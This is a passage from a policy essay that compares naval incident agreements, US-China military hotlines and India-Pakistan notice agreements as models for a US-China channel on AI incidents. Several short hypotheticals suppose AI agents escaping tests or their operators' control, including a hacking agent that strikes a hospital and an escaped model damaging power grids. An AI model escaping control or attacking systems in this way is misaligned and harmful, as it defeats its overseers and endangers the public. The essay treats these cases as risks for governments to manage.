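AI developers could adopt something like the naval signals. A company that tests agents might label their network traffic, so that if an agent entered another organisation's computers by mistake, the organisation could quickly see who ran it and whom to call. A hostile intelligence service could copy such a label more easily than it could disguise a destroyer, so the company would also need to keep records and confirm within minutes whether a particular agent was its own.

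### Incident counts and rival explanations

Writers usually quote a fall from 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Pedrozo gives these figures, citing an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, but does not explain how incidents were counted or which year had 100. Other sources also report a fall but give no yearly totals. The Federation of American Scientists quotes John Lehman, then secretary of the US Navy, as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, reports a substantial fall over the agreement's first decade.

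These are American accounts, and the people in them had reasons to think well of the agreement. McKinney criticises Winkler's history of the subject for using almost no Russian sources. The Soviet navy may have kept a different list of incidents that blamed the Americans for most of them. The way incidents were counted may also have changed after 1972, because the new rules gave captains a clearer idea of what to report and gave the navies a way to settle minor cases quietly.

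Even if the fall in incidents was real, the agreement may not have caused all of it. US-Soviet relations were improving generally during the period known as détente, and Nixon and Brezhnev signed their first agreements limiting nuclear weapons the day after the naval one. The US Navy also shrank by more than a third between 1968 and the mid-1970s, so there were fewer ships that could be involved in incidents. And governments tend to negotiate after unusually bad years, which are often followed by milder ones even without an agreement.

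Détente alone cannot explain how the two navies behaved later. In October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Arab-Israeli war. Pedrozo writes that no serious incident occurred between them, partly because of the agreement. Détente was over by the early 1980s, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Lehman still thought relations between the navies were "getting better rather than worse".

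The most convincing evidence comes from cases in which one navy complained and the other changed its behaviour. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. The US Pacific Fleet's commander later summarised the message for Winkler as "If the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out." The harassment stopped, and neither détente nor goodwill could have been the reason, because this was one of the worst moments of the late Cold War.

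Both sides changed their behavior. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes Lehman as saying in 1983 that certain kinds of Soviet harassment had ended after the Americans raised them at the annual meeting. The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers because the Soviets had complained.

Zhang is more sceptical in *Beyond Competition*. He argues that both governments wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other strategic aims, and that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension. In 1973 the fleets did avoid collisions while keeping each other's ships within missile range. But a measure against accidents can succeed without making rivals friendlier, and this one made it less likely that a captain would start a war by mistake, even though both navies remained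 as dangerous as before.

### Annual meetings between naval officers

The first annual review took place in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral Blackie Weinel, who led the American delegation, told his staff not to posture, boast or collect intelligence, and to admit to themselves that the Russians might be right. When the Soviet admiral, Vladimir Alekseyev, asked about his lost luggage, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. According to Winkler, Alekseyev then told everyone what an honest man Weinel was. The meeting produced a protocol in which each side promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's civilian ships.

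It helped that the meetings involved naval officers, who could tell whether a manoeuvre was reckless or merely clumsy and could order their own service to stop it. The meetings also took place away from the press, which made it easier to admit mistakes that few governments would admit in public. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that an American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral conceding that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him.

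The Soviet navy had another reason to protect the agreement. An American delegate told Winkler that the navy valued its direct relationship with the US Navy, which set it apart from the other Soviet services. Pedrozo argues against offering China the same agreement because it would likewise raise the Chinese navy's standing. The United States and China did set up maritime safety talks in 1998, modeled partly on the US-Soviet agreement.

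The annual schedule mattered most when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, replied that the review existed to deal with such violations, and that Moscow might treat a postponement as a breach and demand a new negotiation. The Americans went to Moscow in May as planned but declined the lavish social programme, Winkler writes. Soviet officers kept reminding them that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

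The US and Soviet navies would probably have skipped their 1980 review if they had met only when both governments wanted to. Because the date was already fixed, someone in Washington had to argue for cancelling it, and that argument failed. The reviews continued after the Cold War, and the US and Russian navies held one in July 2017, three years after Russia seized Crimea (EU Reporter, *#INCSEA*, 2017).

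The new US-China AI dialogue could serve a similar purpose if it had fixed dates and reviewed actual incidents, starting with small ones. Engineers from both sides could review a case in which an agent escaped from a test and agree on what a useful notice would have contained. Finding the right people would be harder than it was for the navies. Admirals command the ships involved in incidents at sea, but companies own most frontier models, so a government official might promise a change that he could not simply order.

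### The Black Sea in 1988

The agreement applied only on and over the high seas, and its procedures helped mainly when neither side wanted a collision. On 12 February 1988, the cruiser USS Yorktown and the destroyer USS Caron sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. They were exercising innocent passage, the right of ships to cross another country's territorial waters peacefully, but Moscow denied they had that right there. Two Soviet warships deliberately rammed the American ships, causing minor damage.

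Both sides had acted on purpose. The United States ran a programme of such voyages because, as Aceves explains, it believed that a country could lose its rights at sea by not exercising them, and diplomatic protests had seemed ineffective. The Soviet ships warned the Americans by radio that they had orders to strike, so neither side was surprised, but the ships still collided.

The annual review still helped afterwards. A Soviet admiral complained that summer that such voyages were "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off, according to McKinney. But the officers could not settle the legal dispute behind the collision. The two governments had been discussing the law of the sea since 1986, and in September 1989 they issued a joint statement on the right of innocent passage. The Soviet Union accepted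 the American interpretation, and the United States no longer saw a need to demonstrate the right off Crimea.

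## Military hotlines and conduct rules between the United States and China

Since 1998, the United States and China have set up arrangements much like those of the Cold War, including a leaders' hotline, yearly naval talks and rules for encounters at sea. Their record is the most direct evidence of how the two governments would treat a hotline for AI incidents. In crises in 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, American officials struggled to get an answer from China. Scheduled meetings and calls arranged in advance have worked better, although China has cancelled some of them.

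### What the agreements require

The leaders' hotline is a secure telephone line between Washington and Beijing. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed to set it up in 1997, and it opened the next year. Neither leader has to use it or answer when the other calls.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in January 1998, mostly sets out how to hold meetings (U.S. Department of Defense and Chinese Ministry of National Defense, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, 1998). Delegations led by an admiral or general meet once a year for two or three days, and both sides have to approve the agenda. They can hold a special meeting about a particular concern only if both want one. A side that cannot attend a meeting only has to say so in writing, and either side can leave the agreement with three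 months' notice.

The 1998 US-China agreement contains no rules for captains and pilots, unlike the US-Soviet naval agreement of 1972. The two countries disagree about whether American forces may operate off China's coast at all. The United States holds that foreign militaries may operate freely in a country's exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its shore, while China claims a right to restrict them. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences* describes the 1998 agreement as part of an American effort to settle this dispute. The agreement did not settle it, so a meeting about how to fly safely near China can easily turn into an argument about whether American aircraft may fly there.

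The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence ministries. The Chinese military agreed to it in November 2007 after long American pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, and it opened in 2008. Each call requires 48 hours' notice, which is fine for a planned conversation between ministers but too slow for an emergency. If two aircraft collided, the governments could draw conclusions about the collision well before they spoke.

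In November 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced two memoranda. One set up arrangements for the two countries to observe each other's exercises and to give voluntary notice of major military activities, such as new defence policies and strategies. American officials hoped to add notice of missile launches, but the two sides never agreed on that.

The other memorandum sets out how warships should behave when they meet. Crews should keep a safe distance, signal their intentions and avoid pointing weapons or fire-control radar at the other ship. In September 2015, the governments added a procedure for using the Defense Telephone Link in a crisis and similar rules for aircraft, under which pilots should also refrain from rude gestures. Crews have to judge for themselves what distance is safe, and neither memorandum is legally binding.

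The Chinese and American governments have agreed on how to communicate and how their forces should behave at close quarters, but neither has a binding duty to tell the other about an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a duty for nuclear accidents in 1971.

### Unanswered calls

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, and Clinton and Jiang did not speak until 14 May. By then crowds had stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and Chinese state media had taken several days to report Clinton's public apology.

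A quicker call would probably not have persuaded Jiang that the bombing was a mistake, since Beijing still rejected the American explanation after hearing it in detail. It might have helped protect the diplomats in Beijing. But Chinese leaders had to decide how much anger to show in public before they could decide what to say in private, and a phone call did not make that first decision easier.

The collision near Hainan is a better test, because both sides urgently needed facts. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter struck an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea, and the Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan with 24 people on board. Washington wanted to know whether they were safe, and Beijing wanted to know why the plane had landed without permission. Elmgren and Koh record that the hotline again went unanswered.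 China held the crew for 11 days, and Jiang demanded an apology and compensation. The crew went home after the American ambassador signed a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing, without accepting blame for the collision.

The maritime agreement was already three years old and allowed for special meetings on this sort of problem, but the two sides did not hold one until September. They had also fallen behind the yearly schedule. The April 2002 talks were only the third annual meeting since January 1998, according to a joint summary distributed by the Office of International Information Programs (2002).

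In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The dispute that followed did not stem from an accident, and each government understood quite well what the other was doing. China held large military exercises around the island and cancelled the maritime safety meetings, a planned round of defence policy talks and talks between senior regional commanders. Elmgren and Koh note that Beijing never formally suspended the Defense Telephone Link but made it effectively unusable. The exercises made a collision more likely just as the two militaries lost the means to discuss one.

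The balloon incident of early 2023 is the closest example of the kind of event a "no surprises" rule is meant for. A large Chinese balloon drifted across Alaska, Canada and the continental United States before an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, that day. Beijing refused, and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere to talk.

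China said the balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 was a weather balloon blown off course, while the United States called it a spy balloon. Both may have been partly right. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, later said that strong winds had probably carried it over the country and that it had sent no intelligence back to China. If so, Beijing had a good reason not to report a real accident, because Washington would then have asked what the balloon was carrying.

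The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a Chinese intelligence agency loses control of an agent it built to break into foreign networks, and the agent attacks an American hospital nobody had targeted. Beijing could honestly tell Washington that the attack was unintended, but doing so would reveal the programme. If it called the agent a commercial product, American engineers might well expose the lie. Silence would then look safest to the officials deciding, even though it would leave Washington to assume the worst.

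### Calls and meetings that worked

The most striking success is a call the United States made before anything had gone wrong. In October 2020, US intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders were worried about an American attack around the time of the presidential election. On 30 October, Milley called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to tell him that the United States was not going to attack. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa write in *Peril* (2021) that Milley also promised to call Li beforehand if that ever changed, so that an attack would not come as a surprise. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that his task had been to calm the situation and that he was certain President Donald Trump had not intended to attack.

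It isn't clear how much Li believed Milley, or how serious the Chinese fear was. But several conditions helped the call's chances of working. The fear was unfounded, so an honest message could correct it. The two generals had known each other for years. Nobody had died, so neither side was waiting for an apology. Li could also find out within a few weeks whether Milley had told the truth.

When the book came out, Trump and others accused Milley of treason over the call, and some members of Congress demanded his resignation. His promise to warn Li of an attack drew most of the anger, which was reasonable because few governments would want their top general to keep such a promise. An official who tells Beijing that an American model has escaped could face some of the same criticism, so the official will need clear written authority to send the message.

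Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two countries' top officers spoke that December. In April 2024 their naval and air officers resumed the maritime safety talks, and their defence ministers spoke by phone. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) described the ministers' call as one of many such conversations. The American and Chinese commanders responsible for the South China Sea spoke in September.

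In November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in military talks in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The two militaries still held their yearly maritime safety meeting that month. Refusing to meet a minister makes headlines and so works better as a protest than skipping a working group, which few people outside the two navies would notice.

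Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as a model for an AI dialogue because the talks show that Washington and Beijing can keep meeting regularly on a narrow subject when both see some value in it. That seems right, since the agreement is now 28 years old and has survived several periods of very bad relations, though with interruptions. But lasting a long time is a modest achievement for a safety measure, and it is hard to name a crisis that these meetings shortened. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, which sends the American delegation, says the talks are meant to increase safety and manage risk, not to resolve disagreements.

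The notices that the 2014 memorandum encourages are even harder to judge because the two governments do not publish them. Outsiders can't tell how many they have sent or whether any prevented a misunderstanding. China's most useful recent notice was probably the one it gave before its Pacific missile test in September 2024, and no agreement with the United States required China to give it.

### Counts of risky intercepts

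In an intercept, an aircraft approaches another country's aircraft to identify or escort it. Most intercepts are routine. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft by Chinese aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. It counted about 100 more against US allies and partners. Coercive and risky intercepts included very close or very fast approaches, reckless manoeuvres, lasers pointed at aircraft, and flares released near them.

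If the two periods are comparable, the yearly rate rose at least fivefold. The safety rules for aircraft had been in force since 2015, so they did not prevent the rise. In its next yearly report, in December 2024, the Pentagon described a marked fall after the Biden-Xi meeting of November 2023. The rules had not changed, and Chinese pilots had presumably not become much more skilful. The rate most likely rose and fell because Chinese commanders wanted more pressure on American flights during the rise and less after the meeting.

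The rules may still be useful. Nobody knows how many risky intercepts there would have been without them, and the two militaries can at least refer to an agreed standard when they complain. The published figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison because the "previous decade" began several years before the rules and ended several years after them.

The counts also depend on American judgement, because "coercive and risky" is the Pentagon's own category rather than a list of proven violations. The Pentagon published the total with photographs and videos as part of a campaign to embarrass Beijing, but did not say how many patrols the United States had flown. More patrols would have created more chances for a risky intercept. China's Defence Ministry replied later that month with its own footage, accusing an American destroyer of harassing Chinese warships. An AI incident count would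 have the same weakness if each government decided what belonged on its own list.

### Why Beijing often does not answer

Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, complained in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. Calls go unanswered partly because of how China makes decisions. The armed forces answer to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. The defence minister, whom American defence secretaries usually try to call, commands no troops. An officer who answered the phone early in a crisis would have to speak before the leadership had agreed on a position, and might later have to defend what they said.

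Recent purges must have made officers more careful. Beijing Bulletin's *China reduces its footprint at Shangri-La Dialogue* (2026) reports that former defence minister Wei Fenghe and his successor, Li Shangfu, have both received suspended death sentences. Their cases concerned corruption, not contacts with Americans. Still, China sent neither a minister nor a serving commander to the Shangri-La Dialogue, Asia's main gathering of defence officials, in May 2026.

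These reasons explain slow answers better than they explain cancelled talks. Beijing also withholds contact as leverage or punishment, which works only because Washington visibly wants the contact more than Beijing does. The Congressional Research Service describes a cycle in which the Chinese military suspends exchanges, blames American "obstacles" such as arms sales to Taiwan and patrols near China, and then tries to gain from the timing of their return. The military did this after arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010, and the Pentagon accused it of "continued politicization".

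The United States has cut military contacts too. It suspended them in 1989 after Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing, and Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, restricted them again after the Hainan collision because "it really wasn't business as usual". American officials can fairly say that Beijing has done this more often and at more dangerous moments.

Chinese officials also have a more principled objection, which is that safety rules make American patrols near China less risky and so encourage more of them. On this view, some danger is useful because it might make the United States hesitate to send patrols. American officials have heard the rules compared to seat belts, which supposedly encourage drivers to speed. Li Shangfu made a similar point in Singapore in June 2023, saying that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from other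 countries' waters and airspace.

Washington replies that its ships and aircraft operate where international law allows, and that China's navy does the same near American territory. Austin told the same conference that dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity. History also counts against the Chinese argument, because American reconnaissance flights continued for decades without any bilateral rules. They resumed within weeks of the Hainan collision, despite the crew's 11 days of captivity, so a lack of telephone contact is unlikely to stop them. The argument may still be right to a small degree, because commanders consider risk when they decide how close to send a particular flight.

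American sceptics doubt the value of these contacts for a different reason. In the Congressional Research Service's summary, they hold that the two militaries mainly have competing interests and that misunderstanding is a smaller problem. The events of 2022 support this view, but those of 2001 and October 2020 do not. Silence also does harm, even between rivals who understand each other fairly well. After China destroyed a satellite in a weapons test in January 2007, the Pentagon official Richard Lawless told Congress that without an adequate explanation of China's growing forces, the United States was left "having to assume the most dangerous intent a capability offers".

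Not all of this would carry over to AI. American ships patrol near China far more than Chinese ships patrol near the United States, so Beijing has reason to think that safety at sea mainly benefits the United States. But an escaped AI model could damage either country's power grid, whoever built it, so Beijing would have more to lose by ignoring a call about one. It might still object that a reliable channel would encourage American companies to take greater risks, because they could expect diplomats to settle any dispute afterwards.

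The record gives only limited support to Elmgren and Koh's preference for civilian agencies to run the AI channel. The hotline that went unanswered in 1999 and 2001 connected the countries' leaders, not their militaries. In August 2022, Beijing also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation against illegal drugs. Using civilian staff would probably protect the channel somewhat from political anger, but leaders who were angry enough could still order them not to reply.

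### The 2026 pledge on military crises

Beijing has sounded more interested in crisis communication this year. After Trump's visit in May, Xi said the two sides should make good use of their diplomatic and military channels. Elmgren and Koh read this as possibly a positive sign. At the September summit, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told ABC News that the emphasis on such mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy could.

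Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. According to Xinhua, a spokesperson for China's Defence Ministry said the talks, the fourth of their kind, also covered how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation.

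The memorandum has been delayed, and this time the American side may be responsible. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, blamed disagreements within the Trump administration. The negotiators were trying to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit. As of 6 December, there is no public report of a signing.

Xi called for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms at a meeting in Shenzhen with Trump and the Russian president, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The newspaper also quoted Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, as saying that better US-China hotlines would help keep the peace in the region. State media do not usually print such views against the leadership's wishes, so Beijing is probably more open to hotlines now than in 2022 or 2023. The maritime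 talks were under way in Shanghai the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. The two sides reviewed how well they had followed the 2014 encounter rules over the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026), but the short Chinese statement does not give the number of incidents or complaints.

All of these meetings took place while relations between the leaders were unusually warm, so they are weak evidence of whether Beijing would answer during a crisis. Shortening the memorandum's 48 hours' notice to an hour or two could make an answer more likely, as could naming officers on each side who may confirm basic facts at once, such as whether a crew is alive. China's military would find the second change harder to accept, because those officers would have to speak before the leadership had decided what to say.

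## Notice agreements between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have fought several wars, yet they have exchanged some notices on schedule for more than three decades. On 1 January 2026, less than eight months after their worst fighting in years, they exchanged lists of their nuclear sites as usual. They have been much worse at admitting accidents. India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan in March 2022 and took two days to acknowledge it.

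### What the agreements require

The oldest agreement still in use dates from 31 December 1988 and bans attacks on nuclear installations. Each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January, and again whenever they change, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988). The definition of an installation is broad and includes reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. But each side writes its own list and nobody checks it. In the first exchange, in 1992, each reportedly left out an enrichment plant.

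Two agreements signed on 6 April 1991 deal with conventional forces and followed several crises over military exercises. In the winter of 1986–87, India held a huge exercise called Brasstacks near the border, and Pakistan, fearing an invasion, moved its forces. The two governments needed weeks of talks to pull their forces back. Under the agreement on exercises, each side tells the other in advance about large manoeuvres near the border, with longer notice for bigger ones.

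The other 1991 text, the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations*, requires combat aircraft to stay at least 10 kilometres from the other country's airspace in most cases. If one side violates that airspace by accident, it must investigate promptly and tell the other air force the results "without delay".

The 2005 *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles* (Indian Ministry of External Affairs) covers missiles that coast to their targets once their engines burn out. It requires at least three days' notice before a five-day launch window. The sender fills in the dates on a form and confirms that the test will follow the agreement's safety rules, which keep launch sites at least 40 kilometres and impact areas at least 75 kilometres from the border. The form has no space for the type of missile or the place of launch, so it reveals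 even less than the US-Soviet notices did.

The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can change course. Both countries were already developing them or had them in service at the time.

In 2007 the two governments added a duty to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to notify the other immediately of an accident that could spread fallout across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. The country that had the accident must also act to reduce the chance that the other will misread its actions. The agreement lasts for five years at a time. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement*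 (2017) that the governments had extended it in 2012 and again for 2017 to 2022.

The 2007 agreement names two hotlines for urgent messages, one between the countries' top diplomats and one between their directors general of military operations. The military line was set up after the 1971 war, and officers normally speak on it every week. They use it to explain troop movements and complain about firing across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. In February 2021 the two directors general used it to renew a ceasefire there. They also promised to use it to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024).

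### The record of lists and test notices

The exchange of nuclear lists has the best record. Diplomats in Islamabad and New Delhi handed over the latest lists on 1 January 2026, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, counts this as the 35th exchange in a row. The exchanges continued through a war in 1999, a military stand-off in 2001–02 and air strikes in 2019. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls this the only agreement the two countries have "unfailingly" implemented, which implies that they have sometimes neglected the others.

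India and Pakistan have also kept notifying each other of missile tests when relations were bad, though not perfectly. In August 2019, India ended the special status of the part of Kashmir it controls, and Pakistan downgraded relations in protest. Three weeks later, India confirmed that Pakistan had given notice of a missile test. In March 2024, Pakistan acknowledged receiving notice of an Indian test but complained that it had come less than three days ahead. Pakistan could keep its complaint brief and precise because the two sides had agreed on a deadline. The United States and China had no such deadline when they argued over China's missile test in July 2026.

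It is unclear whether India and Pakistan kept sending each other test notices through 2025 and 2026. The 2005 agreement makes the notices confidential, so outsiders usually learn of one only if a government mentions it. India tested several ballistic missiles in the months after the May 2025 fighting and publicly warned aircraft to avoid the area. But the agreement requires public warnings in addition to the private notice, so the warnings don't prove that India notified Pakistan privately.

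### The missile accident of March 2022

At 6:43 pm on 9 March 2022, Pakistani air defence staff detected a fast-moving object over India that then turned towards Pakistan. It was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. Editorji's *Indian missile accident exposes Pakistan's weakness* reports that, by Pakistan's account, the missile spent 3 minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace and came down near the city of Mian Channu at 6:50 pm. It was unarmed, and it damaged some property but killed nobody.

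India used none of its several hotlines to Pakistan. Instead, Indian air force officers shut down their missile systems to prevent further launches, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by NDTV. Pakistan spoke first, on 10 March, when its military spokesman told reporters that the missile was "certainly unarmed" and left India to explain what had happened.

India acknowledged the missile launch on 11 March, blaming a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and calling the accident deeply regrettable. The next day, Pakistan summoned India's most senior diplomat in Islamabad. In *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected such "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation. India conducted the inquiry without Pakistan.

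No agreement clearly required India to notify Pakistan promptly after accidentally firing a missile into its territory. In *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Kimball (2022) contrasts India's delay with the advance notice that the 2005 agreement requires, but that agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and India launched a cruise missile by accident. The 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, and its last announced extension was due to expire in February 2022, about two weeks before the launch.

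The Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies, a Pakistani think tank, argues that India broke the 1991 airspace agreement. This is the best legal case against India, since the agreement covers accidental violations. But its detailed rules cover only aircraft, and it never mentions missiles. Even if it applies, it requires a government to share the results of an investigation, not to warn the other side while the missile is in the air. India's clearest commitment was probably the generals' 2021 promise to use the military hotline for unforeseen situations.

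A faster message could not have affected the flight. The missile landed seven minutes after Pakistan first detected it, which was too little time for the Indian crew to tell their commanders and for the commanders to reach Pakistan's officers. The dangerous period came afterwards, while Pakistan decided how to respond. Bloomberg's *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) reported that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. The report relies on unnamed sources, and preparing a missile does not mean deciding to launch it. But if the report is accurate, a short call that evening could have removed the main reason for preparing a strike.

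Pakistan had good reasons to suspect an accident. A single missile without a warhead, landing near a provincial city, would be an unlikely way to start a war. The ceasefire was holding, and according to the Stimson Center, Pakistan was mainly concerned with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. No one had died, so Pakistan's leaders were under less public pressure to retaliate. If the same missile had hit a crowded building during a crisis, they would have had much less reason to wait. *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, also points out that both sides projected calm afterwards.

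India first blamed a technical malfunction, which also turned out to be wrong. The defence minister no longer mentioned a malfunction when he spoke to parliament the following week, as The Wire noted, and in 2024 the Indian air force told a court that its inquiry had found human error. The crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached while moving it in a convoy, according to *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, an opinion article in Pakistan's The Express Tribune that is sceptical of the official account. India's change of explanation makes such scepticism easier to sustain.

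India and Pakistan did not extend the 2005 agreement to cruise missiles after the accident. The Stimson Center gives two main reasons. India had dismissed the officers involved and reviewed its own procedures, so a new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism. India also presents its cruise missiles as conventional weapons, and putting them under the same rule as ballistic missiles would have undermined that claim. An AI rule could face a similar problem, because a company that calls its new model an ordinary commercial product will not want to list it among developments that might alarm a foreign government.

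### The military line in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Soldiers began firing across the Line of Control almost every night. The two militaries discussed this over their hotline on 29 April, and India warned Pakistan to stop, but the firing continued.

India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir early on 7 May. It said the sites belonged to militant groups and that it had avoided military targets. India's director general of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he had tried to explain this to his Pakistani counterpart just after the strikes. He said Pakistan curtly refused to discuss it and said a severe response was inevitable.

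This notice was unlikely to calm Pakistan, which already knew what India had hit. Pakistan disputed that the sites were terrorist camps and said the strikes had killed civilians. Ghai's message could still have been useful if it had persuaded Pakistan that India did not plan to attack the Pakistani military next, but India bombed Pakistani air bases three days later.

The message also drew criticism in India. After the foreign minister mentioned it publicly, the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi said that telling Pakistan was a crime. The foreign ministry replied that India had sent the message after the strikes began, not before. General Milley faced similar anger in Washington over his calls to China.

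The line was more useful at the end of the conflict. On 10 May, after each side had attacked the other's air bases, the Pakistani High Commission in New Delhi made a request at 12:37 pm for a call between the generals, according to India's Foreign Ministry. The ministry said that Pakistan at first had technical trouble connecting to the line, and that the call took place at 3:35 pm, when the Indian general was available. The generals agreed that all firing would stop at 5 pm. Three hours is a long delay when two nuclear powers are bombing each other, which suggests that even a line used every week needs a backup.

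India and Pakistan agreed to stop at 5 pm, so neither had to stop first. Without a common deadline, if both sides wanted to strike last, each would have had a reason to answer every strike with another. General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting, said in August 2026 that India had planned to make sure it delivered the final strike. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that, by his account, the Pakistani base at Sargodha remained cleared for further attack even after Pakistan had asked to talk.

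India and Pakistan disagree about who deserves credit for the ceasefire. President Donald Trump announced it before either government did and said the United States had mediated. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled it directly. American pressure may well have made both sides more willing to stop fighting, but their generals still needed a way to agree on the time. That night, each side accused the other of violating the ceasefire. Ghai sent a message about the alleged violations over the hotline the next day, and the generals spoke again on 12 May and kept the ceasefire.

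The fighting may also have included an accident much more dangerous than the one in 2022. Chauhan said an Indian Harop, a drone that circles in search of radars and crashes into them, had run low on fuel and come down by mistake on Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) notes that the hills have links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. A government that thinks its enemy is trying to destroy its nuclear weapons has a strong incentive to use them before it loses them.

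India had publicly denied targeting the hills but offered no such explanation for more than a year. It may not have known where the drone had landed. Pakistan also stayed quiet, according to Daily Pakistan's *India denied knowing about Pakistan's Nuclear Facility at Kirana Hills* (2026), perhaps because a complaint would have drawn attention to whatever is there. The 1988 agreement bans only actions "aimed at" damaging nuclear installations, so an accident would not break it, and it doesn't require either side to report one.

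### Why routine notices last and admissions come late

The nuclear lists have several advantages over an accident notice. The exchange date is fixed, which helps when relations are bad, as it did for the US-Soviet naval reviews. Both governments hand over their lists at the same time, so neither appears to give in. The lists also reveal little, since satellites can find most large nuclear sites. India and Pakistan exchange lists of prisoners in the same way twice a year, and they did so on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan, India exchange updated lists of prisoners under consular access agreement* (2026).

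The lists need only a diplomat in each capital to receive them. By contrast, some notices under the 1991 airspace agreement go through the air force officers posted to each country's mission, but the two governments expelled each other's military advisers in April 2025. The US-China AI channel should therefore not depend on a particular attaché or committee that either side might remove during a dispute.

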